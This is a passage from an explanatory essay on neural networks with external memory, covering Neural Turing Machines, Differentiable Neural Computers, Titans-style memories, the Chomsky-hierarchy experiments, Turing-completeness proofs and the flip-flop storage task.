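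The researchers also recorded where the heads wrote and read. The weightings were sharp, with one location for each vector, and the read head visited the same locations in the same order as the write head had. They summed up the procedure roughly like this:

1. Go to a starting location.
2. Until the end marker arrives, write each input vector at the current location and step forward.
3. Go back to the starting location.
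4. Read the current location, output what is there, step forward, and repeat.

The network used content-based addressing to jump back to the start and location-based addressing to step along. The team inferred this from the match between writes and reads, and did not edit the stored vectors to see whether the output would change. I expect it would, because the feedforward controller has no state of its own and so has nowhere else to keep the sequence.

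The procedure stops working after 128 vectors, when the head has gone round the ring and starts to overwrite the beginning of the sequence. A larger matrix would raise that limit. Copying also doesn't test the most important property of a read/write memory, that its locations can be rewritten, because the network starts each sequence with a fresh memory and needs to write to each location only once.

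### Looking up, tallying and losing count

In the harder associative recall task, the network receives a list of items, each made of three six-bit vectors, then one item from the list as a query, and has to answer with the item that came after it. Training lists had 2 to 6 items. The Neural Turing Machine learned the task in about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM hadn't learned it after a million. With a feedforward controller, the Neural Turing Machine was nearly perfect on lists of 12 items, and on lists of 15 its average error was still below one bit per sequence.

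The traces show that at the end of each item, the controller wrote a compressed summary of the item into memory. When the query arrived, it computed the same summary again, found the stored copy by content, and stepped forward one place to the item that followed. The network had in effect made up its own addresses, without being told to summarize anything.

Another task comes closer to testing overwriting. The network reads a string of 200 bits and predicts each next bit, where the chance of a 1 depends on the previous five bits. Every string has its own table of 32 probabilities, so the best strategy is to keep a tally for each five-bit context. Whenever a context recurred, the Neural Turing Machine read the same location as before and wrote to it on the next step, apparently to update the tally. It beat the LSTM by a small margin but never reached the best possible score. In one error it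 seems to have used the location for 01111 when the context was 01101. Unlike a computer's memory, a search by resemblance can confuse neighbouring addresses in this way.

In the sorting task, the network received 20 vectors, each with a priority number, and had to output the 16 highest-priority vectors in order of priority. It learned to use each vector's priority to calculate where to write it in memory, and then read through the memory from one end to the other.

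The Neural Turing Machine's most instructive failure came when it had to copy a sequence a given number of times and then output an end marker. In training, both the length of the sequence and the number of copies went up to ten, and both the Neural Turing Machine and the LSTM learned the task perfectly. Graves and colleagues then tested the networks on sequences twice as long and, separately, on twice as many copies. The LSTM failed both tests. The Neural Turing Machine handled the longer sequences and kept making copies past the tenth, but it lost count and put an end marker after every copy beyond the eleventh. Graves and colleagues attribute this to the number of copies being given as a single scaled quantity, which the network learned to interpret only over the range it had seen. A programmer would have kept a tally in memory, which works for any number, and the Neural Turing Machine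 could have done the same but did not learn to.

### The Differentiable Neural Computer

Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, identified three weaknesses in the Neural Turing Machine. Nothing prevented blocks of stored data from overlapping. The network could not mark a location as free for reuse. If the write head jumped to another part of memory, the read head could not recover the order of the writes before and after the jump.

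Their new design, the Differentiable Neural Computer, keeps the search by content but replaces the ring of shifts with two kinds of bookkeeping. One is a usage figure between 0 and 1 for every location. Writing to a location raises its usage, and the controller can lower it again after a read. New data goes to the least used locations. If the usages in increasing order are *u*<sub>1</sub>, *u*<sub>2</sub> and so on, location *j* in that order gets a weight of

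$$a_j = (1 - u_j) \prod_{i<j} u_i$$

With usages of 0.1, 0.5 and 1, the weights are 0.9, 0.05 and 0. The other addition is a table of links, which records which location the network wrote to next after each write. A head can follow the links forwards or backwards, so the data no longer has to be in neighbouring locations.

The team tested whether the network would reuse memory by giving it only 10 locations and a series of 10 sequences, 50 vectors in all, to copy one after another. The network freed each location as soon as it had read it and wrote the next sequence over the old one. The original copy task had not required such overwriting. The team also trained a network with 256 locations and then changed the size of its memory without further training. With more locations, it could handle larger problems. Gallistel and King complained that neural networks have no separate memory and processor.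 The Neural Turing Machine clearly does, but only because its designers built it that way.

The larger problems were graphs, meaning sets of points with labelled connections. The Differentiable Neural Computer received the connections one at a time in random order and then answered questions about them. After training on random graphs, it was tested on a map of interchange stations in central London. One question was where a passenger ends up after starting at Bond Street and taking the Central line for one stop, the Circle line for four and the Jubilee line for two. It got 98.8% of these seven-step journeys right. The best LSTM the team could find never got past the first and easiest stage of training, reaching 37% accuracy after almost two million examples. The Differentiable Neural Computer did less well at planning routes, finding a shortest path in 55.3% of cases where that path had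 four steps. On an invented family tree, it correctly answered 81.8% of questions such as who Freya's maternal great uncle is.

The team could see how the network answered the questions about journeys because it had stored each connection in its own location. One read head followed the links to fetch the passenger's instructions in order. The other searched by content, using the current station and line with the destination left blank, and retrieved the complete connection. Using the two heads this way would work for any map.

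On bAbI, a set of 20 kinds of simple question about short stories, the best of 20 training runs had an average error of 3.8%, against 7.5% for the best earlier system. The team also trained the network by reward alone to rearrange numbered blocks on a board. The network received several possible goals and was told only later which one to carry out. As soon as it had written down a goal, the team could read its first move from the memory with 89% accuracy, against 17% from knowing only which moves were common, so the network had often worked out and stored that move before it knew which goal to carry out.

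The designers of differentiable neural computers supplied the memory locations, the search, the bookkeeping that picks free space, and the links that preserve order. Outside bAbI, the machines also needed a curriculum, which starts with tiny problems and gradually makes them harder. Wayne and Graves (2016) were therefore too generous when they wrote in *Differentiable neural computers*, an article for general readers, that these machines learn to use their memory "completely from scratch". Still, the network learned some impressive things by itself, including how to use blank destinations on the Underground and to store a plan.

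### Rules that apply to unseen symbols

Even with a memory, a network may learn a rule that works only for the values it saw in training. Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020), in *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, tested for this with 100 images of characters. In one task, the network had to tell whether two images were the same. In another, it had to spot the pattern in a row of three images, such as ABA, and complete a second row in the same way. In the hardest versions, the network trained on five characters, or only two for the same-or-different task, and was tested on characters it had never seen.

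Their Emergent Symbol Binding Network has an LSTM controller and a memory with two columns, one for keys and one for values. A separate network turns each image into a vector *z*, which goes straight into the value column. The LSTM never receives it. The LSTM writes a key of its own next to the value, and when another image comes along, the system compares it with all the stored values and gives the LSTM the key beside the best match:

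$$w = \mathrm{softmax}(M_v \cdot z_t), \qquad k^r_t = g_t \sum_i w_i\,(M_k(i) \,\|\, c_i)$$

*M<sub>v</sub>* and *M<sub>k</sub>* are the two columns, *g* is a gate, and *c* is a confidence value that measures how good the match is and is appended to the key. Suppose a row shows a star, a moon and a star. The LSTM writes one key beside the star and another beside the moon. When the second star arrives, the LSTM gets the first key back. This is enough for it to recognize the pattern ABA, even though it receives no information that the repeated shape is a star.

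This network got at least 95% right on all four tasks, even in the hardest versions. None of the alternatives, including an LSTM, a Transformer and a Neural Turing Machine, did well on those versions. The keys it wrote for new characters were very similar to the ones it had written in training, as they should be if they stand for roles such as "first image" rather than particular shapes. It did about as well with a random image network in place of the trained one, so the result does not depend on the new characters resembling the old ones.

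*Symbolic Binding in Neural Networks through Factorized Memory Systems* (ICLR Blog Track) points out that this memory only adds new entries, so the network cannot overwrite old ones as a Neural Turing Machine can. The designers also decided that the network writes at every step and what value it writes. That left training to find useful keys and a rule for acting on them. This is good evidence that a network can learn to treat keys as variables if its design tightly constrains how it uses memory.

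It is less clear whether a network with more freedom would do the same. Sinha, Webb and Cohen reported in an earlier paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), that a Neural Turing Machine, whose memory is a single matrix, did only slightly better than an LSTM on new symbols. Webb and colleagues accept that the Neural Turing Machine could bind variables in principle, and they mention a 2019 study by Catherine Chen and others in which it did generalize to new objects after training on a much denser sample of the possible objects. So the Neural Turing Machine can apparently learn to do this, but it needs far more examples than a network with the separation built in.

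### Why Transformers took over

*Metalearned Neural Memory* (Munkhdalai, Sordoni and colleagues, 2019) also calls the Neural Turing Machine unstable and difficult to train, and suggests that data collides in its memory because the memory has a fixed size and no way to free a location. *Biological learning in key-value memory networks* (Tyulmankov, Fang and colleagues, 2021) remarks that good strategies for writing to memory can be difficult to learn, and lists several later models that simply add each new memory after the last. These are passing comments, not measurements, but they fit with the Differentiable Neural Computer's need for a curriculum. Some designers tried simpler stores, such as the Stack-RNN's stack and the Tape-RNN's tape.

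The Transformer adds every new item at the end of its memory, so it doesn't have to learn where to write. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) describes the Transformer's keys and values as a memory that grows with the text, because the model appends a new pair for each token and compresses nothing. The Transformer reads from this memory through attention, which is much like the Neural Turing Machine's search by content. It kept the part of the design that was easy to train, and dropped erasing, sharpening and the heads that move from one location to the next.

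The Transformer also trains much faster, which probably mattered more. A Neural Turing Machine has to finish one step before it starts the next, because what it reads depends on what it has just written and where its heads were. Pan and Behrouz (2026) explain in *Titan-Llama* that attention lets a Transformer process all the positions in a text in parallel. That makes it practical to train on enormous amounts of text, while recurrent designs are harder to scale up.

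The drawback of standard attention is that it never removes anything from memory. It compares every token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work, and a model in use has to store a growing list of keys and values.

### Memories that change while the model runs

This growing need for computing resources has brought back the fixed-size memory that a network writes to as it runs. In several recent designs, the memory is a small neural network, and writing to it means changing the memory's weights while the model is in use. The rest of the model keeps the weights it learned in training.

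Munkhdalai and colleagues built such a memory in 2019. To read it, the controller feeds a key into the small network *f* and takes whatever comes out. To write, it takes one step of gradient descent that brings the output for a key *k* closer to the wanted value *v*:

$$\phi_t = \phi_{t-1} - \beta_t \nabla \lVert f_{\phi_{t-1}}(k_t) - v_t \rVert^2$$

Here *φ* stands for the weights of the memory, and the controller chooses the step size, *β*. Training through these steps takes a lot of computation, so the team also developed an update rule for the weights that needs less, and trained it along with everything else.

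A memory with only two weights shows the weakness of this kind of store. Reading it means multiplying the weights by the two numbers of a key and adding the results, and each write removes the whole error for its key. If the four-line program runs with the key (1, 0) for x and (0, 1) for y, the memory correctly gives 3 for y at the end. If the key for y is instead (0.6, 0.8), which overlaps with x's, the write "x = 7" changes the value read for y to about 5. Because the memory has no separate places, one write disturbs another unless the network has learned to give them very different keys. A large memory would run the four-line program safely, but writes might still interfere when the network reads a long text with thousands of facts.

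Titans, which Behrouz and colleagues developed at Google, uses the same basic write and adds two features:

$$M_t = (1 - \alpha)\, M_{t-1} + S_t, \qquad S_t = \eta\, S_{t-1} - \theta\, G_t$$

*M* is the memory, and *G* is the gradient of its error on the new token. The team calls this gradient the surprise, and it is large when the token is unexpected given what is in the memory. *S* carries some of the surprise over to the following tokens, since what comes just after a surprising event may also be worth storing. *α* controls forgetting, and a value near 1 clears the memory. The model learns beforehand, through ordinary training, how to turn a token into a key and a value and how to set *α*, *η* and *θ* for each token. While the model runs, only the memory's weights change. *Decision Titan* (2026) applies the same kind of module to learning from recorded behaviour and its rewards.

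In one test, models had to find a number hidden in a text of about 16,000 tokens. Three other recent recurrent models got between 0% and 5.4% right. The Titans memory got 80.2% without any attention, and 97.4% in the version that feeds its output into an attention layer. On a separate long-text test, the memory alone scored 92.7%. Its score fell to 85.6% without forgetting and to 87.1% without the carried-over surprise, so both seem to matter.

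*Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that these results were difficult to reproduce, because the original paper came without code and left several design choices unclear. The forgetting is also less selective than in the Neural Turing Machine, which erases at chosen locations. In Titans, *α* fades the whole memory at once, so replacing a single fact depends on the gradient step. Finding a hidden number does not test whether the model can replace a fact, because the number appears once and never changes.

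*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tested storage and retrieval separately in a small Titans model given 10 to 50 facts. The model's training error on the facts fell to zero, which the researchers count as perfect storage. But it completed only 0% to 40% of the facts correctly without options to choose from, and 45% to 85% with them. An ordinary lookup table with exact addresses scored 100% throughout. The researchers who ran the test also proposed the table, and the model was too small to show how a large one would behave. Still, the result is what one would expect from a memory in which the facts share the same weights.

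In the 2026 successor, Pan and Behrouz took an existing Transformer, the one-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.2, and left all its weights unchanged. They restricted attention in its first four layers to the current segment of the text, and added small memories to stand in for the text those layers could no longer attend to. The memories added about 1% to the model's size, and were trained on texts of at most 16,000 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model had to retrieve either one fact or several from a text.

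| Length of text in tokens (approximate) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, original model | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | 99.3 |
| One fact, segments without memory | 10.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One fact, segments with memory | 97.3 | 96 | 88 | 78.7 |
| Several facts, original model | 99.5 | 94 | 94 | 83.5 |
| Several facts, segments without memory | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Several facts, segments with memory | 96.5 | 90.5 | 70.5 | 34.5 |

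At short lengths the model clearly relies mostly on the memories, since it can hardly answer without them. Accuracy falls as the text gets longer, and falls fastest when the model needs several facts, which again looks like crowding in a store of fixed size. Beyond the length of the training texts, the model is also failing to generalize to longer texts, and this test cannot separate the two effects. But the model is faster, producing each new token in about 69% of the time the original takes.

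All of these models select what to store without instructions from a person. In *Tell Me What To Learn*, Bennett, Zollo and Zemel (2026) let a person specify this in plain language. Their model receives a document with an instruction, for example to learn from a nurse's calls when to send a patient to a doctor but to ignore any doses the nurse mentions, and updates its memory accordingly. To check that the model was not relying on what it already knew, the researchers used false facts, such as that Angola is in Antarctica. The model should give the false answer if the instruction covered that fact and the true answer if it did not. In both cases it should still place Kenya in Africa, just as a write to x should leave y unchanged. The model followed kinds of instruction it had not seen in training, and it was better at ignoring what it should ignore than models that kept the documents in their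 input or searched for them when needed. The researchers also intervened on the model and found that the instruction changed what went into the memory, not only what the model later paid attention to.

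## Fifteen tasks on longer strings: networks with and without a built-in memory

With the right weights, an ordinary recurrent network or Transformer could manage without a built-in memory like the Neural Turing Machine's. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, tested whether training finds such weights. They trained 20,910 networks, some with a built-in memory and some without, on strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested them on strings of up to 500.

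### Proofs that suitable weights exist

The proofs compare networks with a Turing machine, an idealized computer with a fixed number of internal states and a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing one cell at a time. A Turing machine can calculate anything a digital computer can, though usually much more slowly. A family of networks is Turing complete if, for every Turing machine, some network in the family gives the same answers.

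Siegelmann and Sontag (1992), in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, proved this for recurrent networks by fitting the whole tape into two numbers. Cutting the tape at the head leaves two stacks, which are stores that give access only to the item on top. One stack holds the symbols to the left of the head and the other holds those to the right. Each stack becomes a fraction in base 4, in which the digit 1 stands for the symbol 0 and the digit 3 for the symbol 1. A stack with a 1 on top of a 0 is then 0.31 in base 4, or 3/4 + 1/16 = 0.8125. If *q* is this fraction, and *σ* is a function that turns anything below 0 into 0 and anything above 1 into 1, the network can work on the stack like this:

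| Operation | Calculation | Result for a stack with 1 on top of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top symbol | *σ*(4*q* − 2) | 1 |
| Remove a 1 from the top | 4*q* − 3 | 0.25, a stack that holds only a 0 |
| Put another 1 on top | *q*/4 + 3/4 | 0.953, a stack that holds 1, 1 and 0 |

Each calculation consists of multiplying, adding and clipping, which the units of such a network already do. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that a network of only 1,058 units can run any program.

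They implemented a memory inside an otherwise ordinary network by working out the weights by hand. The network also needs numbers of unlimited precision. Each symbol takes two binary digits, and a standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 digits of precision, so a stack of 13 symbols can lose the one at the bottom.

Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that Transformers are Turing complete as well. Their Transformer outputs one vector for each step of the Turing machine, which records the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To produce the next vector, it goes through three stages:

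1. It looks up what the machine does in that state with that symbol, meaning what it writes, which way it moves and which state it enters.
2. It works out from all the moves so far which cell the head has reached.
3. It finds the latest step at which the machine wrote to that cell, and copies the symbol from that step.

The Transformer thus searches a record for the latest write instead of overwriting, as it could with x in the four-line program.

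This proof also assumes unlimited precision, because the Transformer has to distinguish any number of positions. And it assumes hard attention, which gives all its weight to the best match, while real Transformers spread some weight over every token. Pérez and colleagues show that if a Transformer has no information about position and every token can attend to the whole input, its answer depends only on the proportions of the symbols. It gives the same answer for "ab" and "aabb", so it cannot determine whether a string has an even number of a's. In *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020) gave a simpler proof, in which a Transformer imitates a recurrent network step by step. They also showed that explicit information about position is unnecessary if each token can attend only to earlier ones.

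More recent proofs don't need unlimited precision, but they need something else to grow with the problem. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, keep the weights and the precision fixed. Their Transformer uses its text as a queue, reading the oldest token and adding a new one at the end. As the text gets longer, the context window (the stretch of text the model can attend to) has to grow, and the way the model encodes distances has to change. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, use ordinary attention and numbers of the precision common in practice, but their network needs more layers and wider vectors for longer computations. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that if nothing grows except the text,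 a Transformer of limited precision cannot be Turing complete, or even do arithmetic on expressions of every length. This is consistent with Li and Wang's result, because they allow the encoding of distances to change.

None of these proofs involves training. To test whether their theory gives good hints about it, Brösamle and Eckstein trained small Transformers to imitate a search program that solves Sudokus. The models that regularly replaced their written working with a short summary solved very hard puzzles. Models of the same size that kept all their working failed once it passed a certain length. Larger models coped with longer working, as the theory suggests, while using more precise numbers hardly helped. But Brösamle and Eckstein warn that their theory overestimates what training achieves, since Transformers are hard to train even on tasks that need only a few internal states.

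### Sorting tasks by the memory they need

Delétang and colleagues chose their 15 tasks using the Chomsky hierarchy, a classification of formal languages that the linguist Noam Chomsky introduced in 1956. Its levels correspond to machines with increasingly flexible memories, and three of these levels matter here.

A finite-state machine has a fixed number of internal states and no other memory. It can tell whether a string contains an even number of b's, because it only has to remember "even" or "odd". But it can't reverse arbitrary strings, because it would have to remember the whole string, and there are more possible strings than it has states.

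A machine with a stack can reverse a string by putting each symbol on the stack and then taking them all off. But it cannot write the string out twice in the original order, because the first symbol is at the bottom and the machine can reach it only by removing everything above it. It needs a tape for that, because the head can move to any cell on a tape without erasing the others.

The team trained five kinds of network:

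- a plain recurrent network
- an LSTM
- a Transformer with five layers
- a Stack-RNN, which is a recurrent network with a built-in stack
- a Tape-RNN, which is a recurrent network with a built-in tape

Each network learned a single task from scratch on freshly generated random strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and was then tested on strings of 41 to 500 symbols. The score is the percentage of output symbols the network got right, averaged over the test lengths, and the team counted 90% as success. They ran each design from ten random starting points, with various settings, and reported the best result, because they wanted to know whether the design could learn the task at all. The table gives five of the tasks. Guessing would score 50% on the first four and 20% on Bucket Sort, which requires putting a string of digits from 0 to 4 in order.

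| Task | Plain recurrent | LSTM | Transformer | Stack-RNN | Tape-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse String | 62.0 | 60.9 | 62.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Duplicate String | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 52.8 | 100 |
| Binary Addition | 50.3 | 55.5 | 54.3 | 52.7 | 100 |
| Binary Multiplication | 50.0 | 53.1 | 52.2 | 52.7 | 58.5 |
| Bucket Sort | 27.9 | 99.3 | 91.9 | 78.1 | 70.7 |

These scores are dated because they describe small networks from 2022. Current language models are much larger and are trained on a great deal of text before being tested.

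The recurrent networks' results largely follow the hierarchy. The plain network solved only the four finite-state tasks. The Stack-RNN also solved three of the four tasks that need a stack, and the Tape-RNN four of the seven that need a tape. The LSTM did better than the plain network on Bucket Sort because that task only requires counting how often each digit occurs, and an LSTM's memory cells can serve as counters.

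The Transformers did not fit the scheme. They could sort, a task whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the input, but scored only 52% on deciding whether a string has an even number of b's, which takes a single bit of memory.

No network could multiply. The number of steps in the usual method grows with the square of the input's length, but these networks perform only one step per input symbol.

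Reporting the best run makes the Tape-RNN look more reliable than it was. It averaged 90% on Duplicate String and 74% on Binary Addition over the ten starting points. The team also gave it more chances than the other networks, trying 180 runs per task compared with 30 for the plain recurrent network. More runs would probably not have helped the plain network, though, because its ten runs on Duplicate String averaged 50.2% with almost no variation.

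### How the Stack-RNN used its stack

The Stack-RNN, which Joulin and Mikolov introduced in 2015, has a recurrent network as its controller. Each cell of the stack holds eight numbers. At every step the controller proposes a new item and divides a total weight of 1 between three actions, which are pushing the new item onto the stack, popping the top item off, and leaving the stack alone. The new content of cell *i*, counting down from the top, is a mixture of the three outcomes:

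$$S_t(i) = a_{\text{push}}\, S_{t-1}(i-1) + a_{\text{pop}}\, S_{t-1}(i+1) + a_{\text{stay}}\, S_{t-1}(i)$$

For the top cell, where *i* is 1, the new item replaces *S*(0). If the controller gives a weight of 0.9 to pushing and 0.1 to leaving the stack alone, the top cell holds a mix of 90% new item and 10% old item. As in the Neural Turing Machine, the controller has to learn to put nearly all the weight on one action to limit this mixing.

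The network learned when to use its stack as well as how. On Reverse String, it pushed every symbol until the first blank arrived, then popped until the stack was empty. In arithmetic with brackets, it pushed the result so far whenever a bracket opened, did the sum inside the bracket in its internal state, and popped the old result when the bracket closed. To tell whether the number of b's was even, it used only its internal state and never pushed anything.

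When trained only on strings shorter than 10 symbols, the networks failed on longer ones, apparently because they had memorized the few short strings.

On Bucket Sort, the Stack-RNN kept several counters in its stack at once by blending the push action with the action that leaves the stack unchanged, but it did not do this well enough to score 90%.

The controller's success at reversing is a fairly modest achievement, because a stack always returns items in reverse order. The designers had supplied the part that is hard for an ordinary network, so the controller only had to learn to switch from pushing to popping when the input ends.

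### What the tape's jumps give away

The Tape-RNN, which borrows from the earlier Baby-NTM, has a head that is always at one position on a tape. Its controller mixes five actions the same way the Stack-RNN mixes its own. In the table, *ℓ* is the length of the input string.

| Action | Writes at the current cell? | Movement of the head |
|---|---|---|
| Write-left | Yes | One cell to the left |
| Write-right | Yes | One cell to the right |
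| Write-stay | Yes | None |
| Jump-left | No | *ℓ* cells to the left |
| Jump-right | No | *ℓ* cells to the right |

The jumps make some of the tasks much easier. A network that copies a string has to return to the start of the string after writing it. With one-cell moves, it would need to mark the starting cell and step back until it found the mark, or count its steps. The Neural Turing Machine solved this in its copy task by searching for the starting location by content. The Tape-RNN has a single action that covers exactly the right distance, which the designers recalculate for every string. Much of the generalization to longer strings is therefore built into the action, since a network that has learned to jump back at the end of a 40-symbol string will also land in the right place after 500 symbols.

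Delétang and colleagues traced how one of these networks handled the string "aaba", which it had to output twice. It first wrote the symbols while moving left. Then it mixed jump-right with write-stay, which put a second copy of the string on the tape in a single step, and used another jump-right to return to the start. It waited there until it had to answer, then moved left, reading out all eight symbols. This is a clever use of the blurred actions, since no single action copies a string, but it depends on the jump being exactly one string long.

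The designers could also give the Tape-RNN time to rearrange its tape by adding blank steps between the input and the answer, either as many as the input has symbols or twice as many.

The jumps help less with addition. The input might be "10010 + 101", and the plus sign can come anywhere, so a jump the length of the input doesn't line up the digits of the two numbers. The perfect score on Binary Addition is therefore better evidence of a learned procedure than the one on Duplicate String, but the low average suggests that training often failed to find that procedure. Training a tape network that can move only one cell at a time would show how much the jumps contributed.

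Both memory networks learned when to use operations that people had designed with such tasks in mind. The scores of the Stack-RNN and Tape-RNN show that this is far easier than learning to simulate a stack or tape without one built in, at least for networks of this size.

### Were the Transformers given a fair test?

Unlike language models, the Transformers in the main comparison could not read their own output. They received the input followed by blanks and had to fill in all the blanks at once. They had only five layers, so they could perform few steps of computation.

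Delétang's team also trained Transformers that read their own output. Their best score on Duplicate String was 100%, up from 52.8%, and their average over the runs was 93%. Binary Addition improved from 54% to 69%, but Reverse String remained close to chance, at 54%, and Bucket Sort fell from 92% to 40%.

The objection is therefore right about duplicating a string, which a Transformer can do without a tape if it can reread the text. The team suggests that this works because the symbol to copy is always the same distance back. When the model reverses a string, the first symbol it needs is one place back, the next is three places back, and the one after that is five places back, so it has to work out a new distance every time.

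The plain and memory-equipped recurrent networks did about as well with access to their own output as without it. This is expected, because they already have a state that carries information from one step to the next.

A different problem comes from the way Transformers represent order. Attention by itself does not distinguish one position from another, so designers add a position code, which is information about where each token is or how far apart two tokens are. The team tried Transformers with no position code and with four common kinds, and took the best. On strings of more than 40 symbols, every code takes values that did not occur in training. Activity in the first layer of a Transformer looked similar at 40 and 50 symbols but completely different at 150, so the later layers received input unlike any they had been trained on.

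Attention also makes counting hard. In the Cycle Navigation task, the network has to follow moves around a ring of five positions and report where they end. The answer depends on how many moves went each way. But attention weights add up to 1, so a Transformer that attends equally to all the moves gets the proportion of each kind, not the number. One extra forward move changes the proportion by five percentage points in a string of 20 moves but by only 0.2 in a string of 500, where the network can no longer tell the five answers apart. The best Transformer scored 62%, compared with 20% for guessing.

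Making the Transformers bigger didn't help. Delétang and colleagues tried up to 25 layers and ten million training steps, and the networks still solved only Bucket Sort and one easy task that amounts to comparing the first and last symbols. They describe this as a hard limit on what more data and larger models can achieve in their set-up. But they also say they cannot rule out that some weights would solve the tasks, and that they know only that their training did not find them. The proofs of Turing completeness make this caution especially important.

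### Changing how the task is written

Within about a year, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues at Apple had trained Transformers from scratch that could add, and tell whether a count is even, on strings longer than those in training. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), they used ordinary Transformers that read their own output, and changed how they wrote out the problems. They tested the models on inputs ten symbols longer than the longest in training, and counted an answer as correct only if every symbol was right.

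| Task | Exactly right, ten symbols beyond training |
|---|---|
| Addition, usual format | 0% |
| Addition, new format | 100% |
| Even or odd count, usual format | 0% |
| Even or odd count, new format | 100% |
| Finding the most common symbol | 100% |
| Finding the most common symbol, with badly designed working | 0% |
| Copying a string without repeated symbols | 96% |
| Copying a string with repeated symbols | 0% |

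The new formats change the layout of the input and have the model write intermediate steps in a scratchpad. To predict which tasks would work, the group used RASP-L, a small programming language with no loops, in which each line corresponds to at most one Transformer layer. They conjectured that a Transformer will probably generalize to longer inputs if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and the training data rule out any shorter program that works only on short inputs. All the tasks in the table fit this pattern. The conjecture also helps explain why the format matters, since a good one breaks a task that would need a loop into small steps, each of which a short program can do.

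The two copying results probably differ because of how the models look things up. To copy "d b a c", a model that has just written b can search the input for b and write whatever follows it. In "a b a c", a search for a finds two matches, one followed by b and the other by c, so the model also needs to know its position in the string. It seems to need something like location-based addressing, as the Neural Turing Machine did on some tasks.

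It is surprising, then, that the Transformers in Delétang's experiment duplicated strings made of only two symbols, which repeat constantly. The position code is a likely reason. Zhou's group mainly used codes learned separately for each absolute position, whereas Delétang's team tried several codes and credits the success to those that represent the distance between two tokens. With such a code, a model can learn to look back a fixed distance from anywhere in the text. This explanation is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including how strictly answers were scored.

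Zhou and colleagues' successes also cover a smaller range of lengths. Their models mostly had to handle only ten more symbols than in training, while Delétang's networks had to go from 40 to 500. On one task, counting from one number to another, Zhou's models that learned on sequences of 60 or more remained almost perfect up to 150, the longest length tested. Zhou's group still expects some decline at greater lengths, because training is noisy and computers round their numbers.

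### Limits on very long strings

Recent theory explains why some decline is unavoidable. Qiao and colleagues calculated how much a Transformer's output can change when one earlier token in the text changes. For a Transformer with *L* layers and a text of *n* tokens, the change is at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n}$$

where *C* depends on the network but not on the text. As the text gets longer, this shrinks towards zero, so a single token eventually has almost no influence. This is a problem for any task in which one symbol can change the whole answer, such as arithmetic.

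The reason is that the match scores that a fixed network can give its tokens have an upper limit, while the number of tokens competing for attention does not. Suppose the right token scores 10 points more than all the others. Softmax, the function that turns scores into attention weights, then gives it a weight of

$$\frac{e^{10}}{e^{10} + n - 1}$$

which is 96% in a text of 1,000 tokens, 18% in one of 100,000 and 2% in one of a million. Hard attention, which Pérez and colleagues assumed, would not have this problem, because it gives the best match all the weight however many tokens there are. If the margin is 20 instead of 10, however, the right token still gets 99.8% of the weight in a text of a million tokens. The theorem proves that a limit exists, but a well-trained network could be reliable on any text that people actually give it.

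The same applies to the paper's most striking result, that training has zero probability of producing a Transformer that does arithmetic correctly at every length. The result holds even with unlimited precision, but only if the model has few acceptable ways to write out its working. A model that made mistakes only on expressions longer than a billion symbols would still count as a failure.

*How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, a 2026 conference paper, gives a limit that applies to copying. A model that always chooses the most likely next token produces one output for each prompt, so it cannot have more outputs than there are prompts. The paper also proves that the longest output a Transformer can reach grows only in proportion to the length of its prompt, even with unlimited computing time. Beyond a certain length, the share of possible strings that it can be prompted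 to produce falls exponentially. This explains why language models sometimes copy short strings well but suddenly fail on longer ones. The calculated limit was within a factor of ten of the one measured in real models, so it gives only a rough idea of where copying will break down.

One way around these limits is to store the problem outside the Transformer. Qiao and colleagues prove that Transformers of limited precision become Turing complete if a program calls them repeatedly and keeps the data in a separate memory. They also tested this with three language models on 1,300 arithmetic expressions of up to 30 operations. The memory held the expression, and the model chose which operation to do next. A simple tool then fetched that operation and its two numbers. The model calculated the result, and another tool wrote it back into the expression.

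On expressions with 30 operations, this method was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate than asking the same model for the answer in one go, even though the model could write out its working in both cases. On short expressions it was sometimes less accurate, because each extra step could introduce a mistake. The tools did no arithmetic. They served much the same purpose as the Tape-RNN's jumps, finding the right numbers and preserving the rest of the expression exactly, so the model never had to copy it.

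## The flip-flop task: learning to store one bit

A network that fails to reverse a string or add two numbers may have failed to store information, to retrieve it, or to calculate with it. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) introduces a task that tests almost nothing but storage. The network has to keep a single bit, replace it at a write instruction, and output it at a read instruction. The task is named after the flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit.

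### One string by hand

A flip-flop string alternates instructions and bits. After w (write) comes a bit to store, and after i (ignore) comes a bit that doesn't matter. After r (read), the network has to supply the bit that followed the latest w. Every string starts with a write and ends with a read. Here the network has to supply the last bit:

`w 1 i 0 r 1 i 0 w 0 i 1 i 1 r ?`

| Instruction | w 1 | i 0 | r 1 | i 0 | w 0 | i 1 | i 1 | r ? |
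|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored bit afterwards | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The answer is 0. Several simple shortcuts fail on this string, because the most recent bit, the first bit written and the most common bit are all 1. The task is like the four-line program with x as its only variable, so it tests storing and overwriting but not addressing.

### How attention finds the latest write, and how it slips

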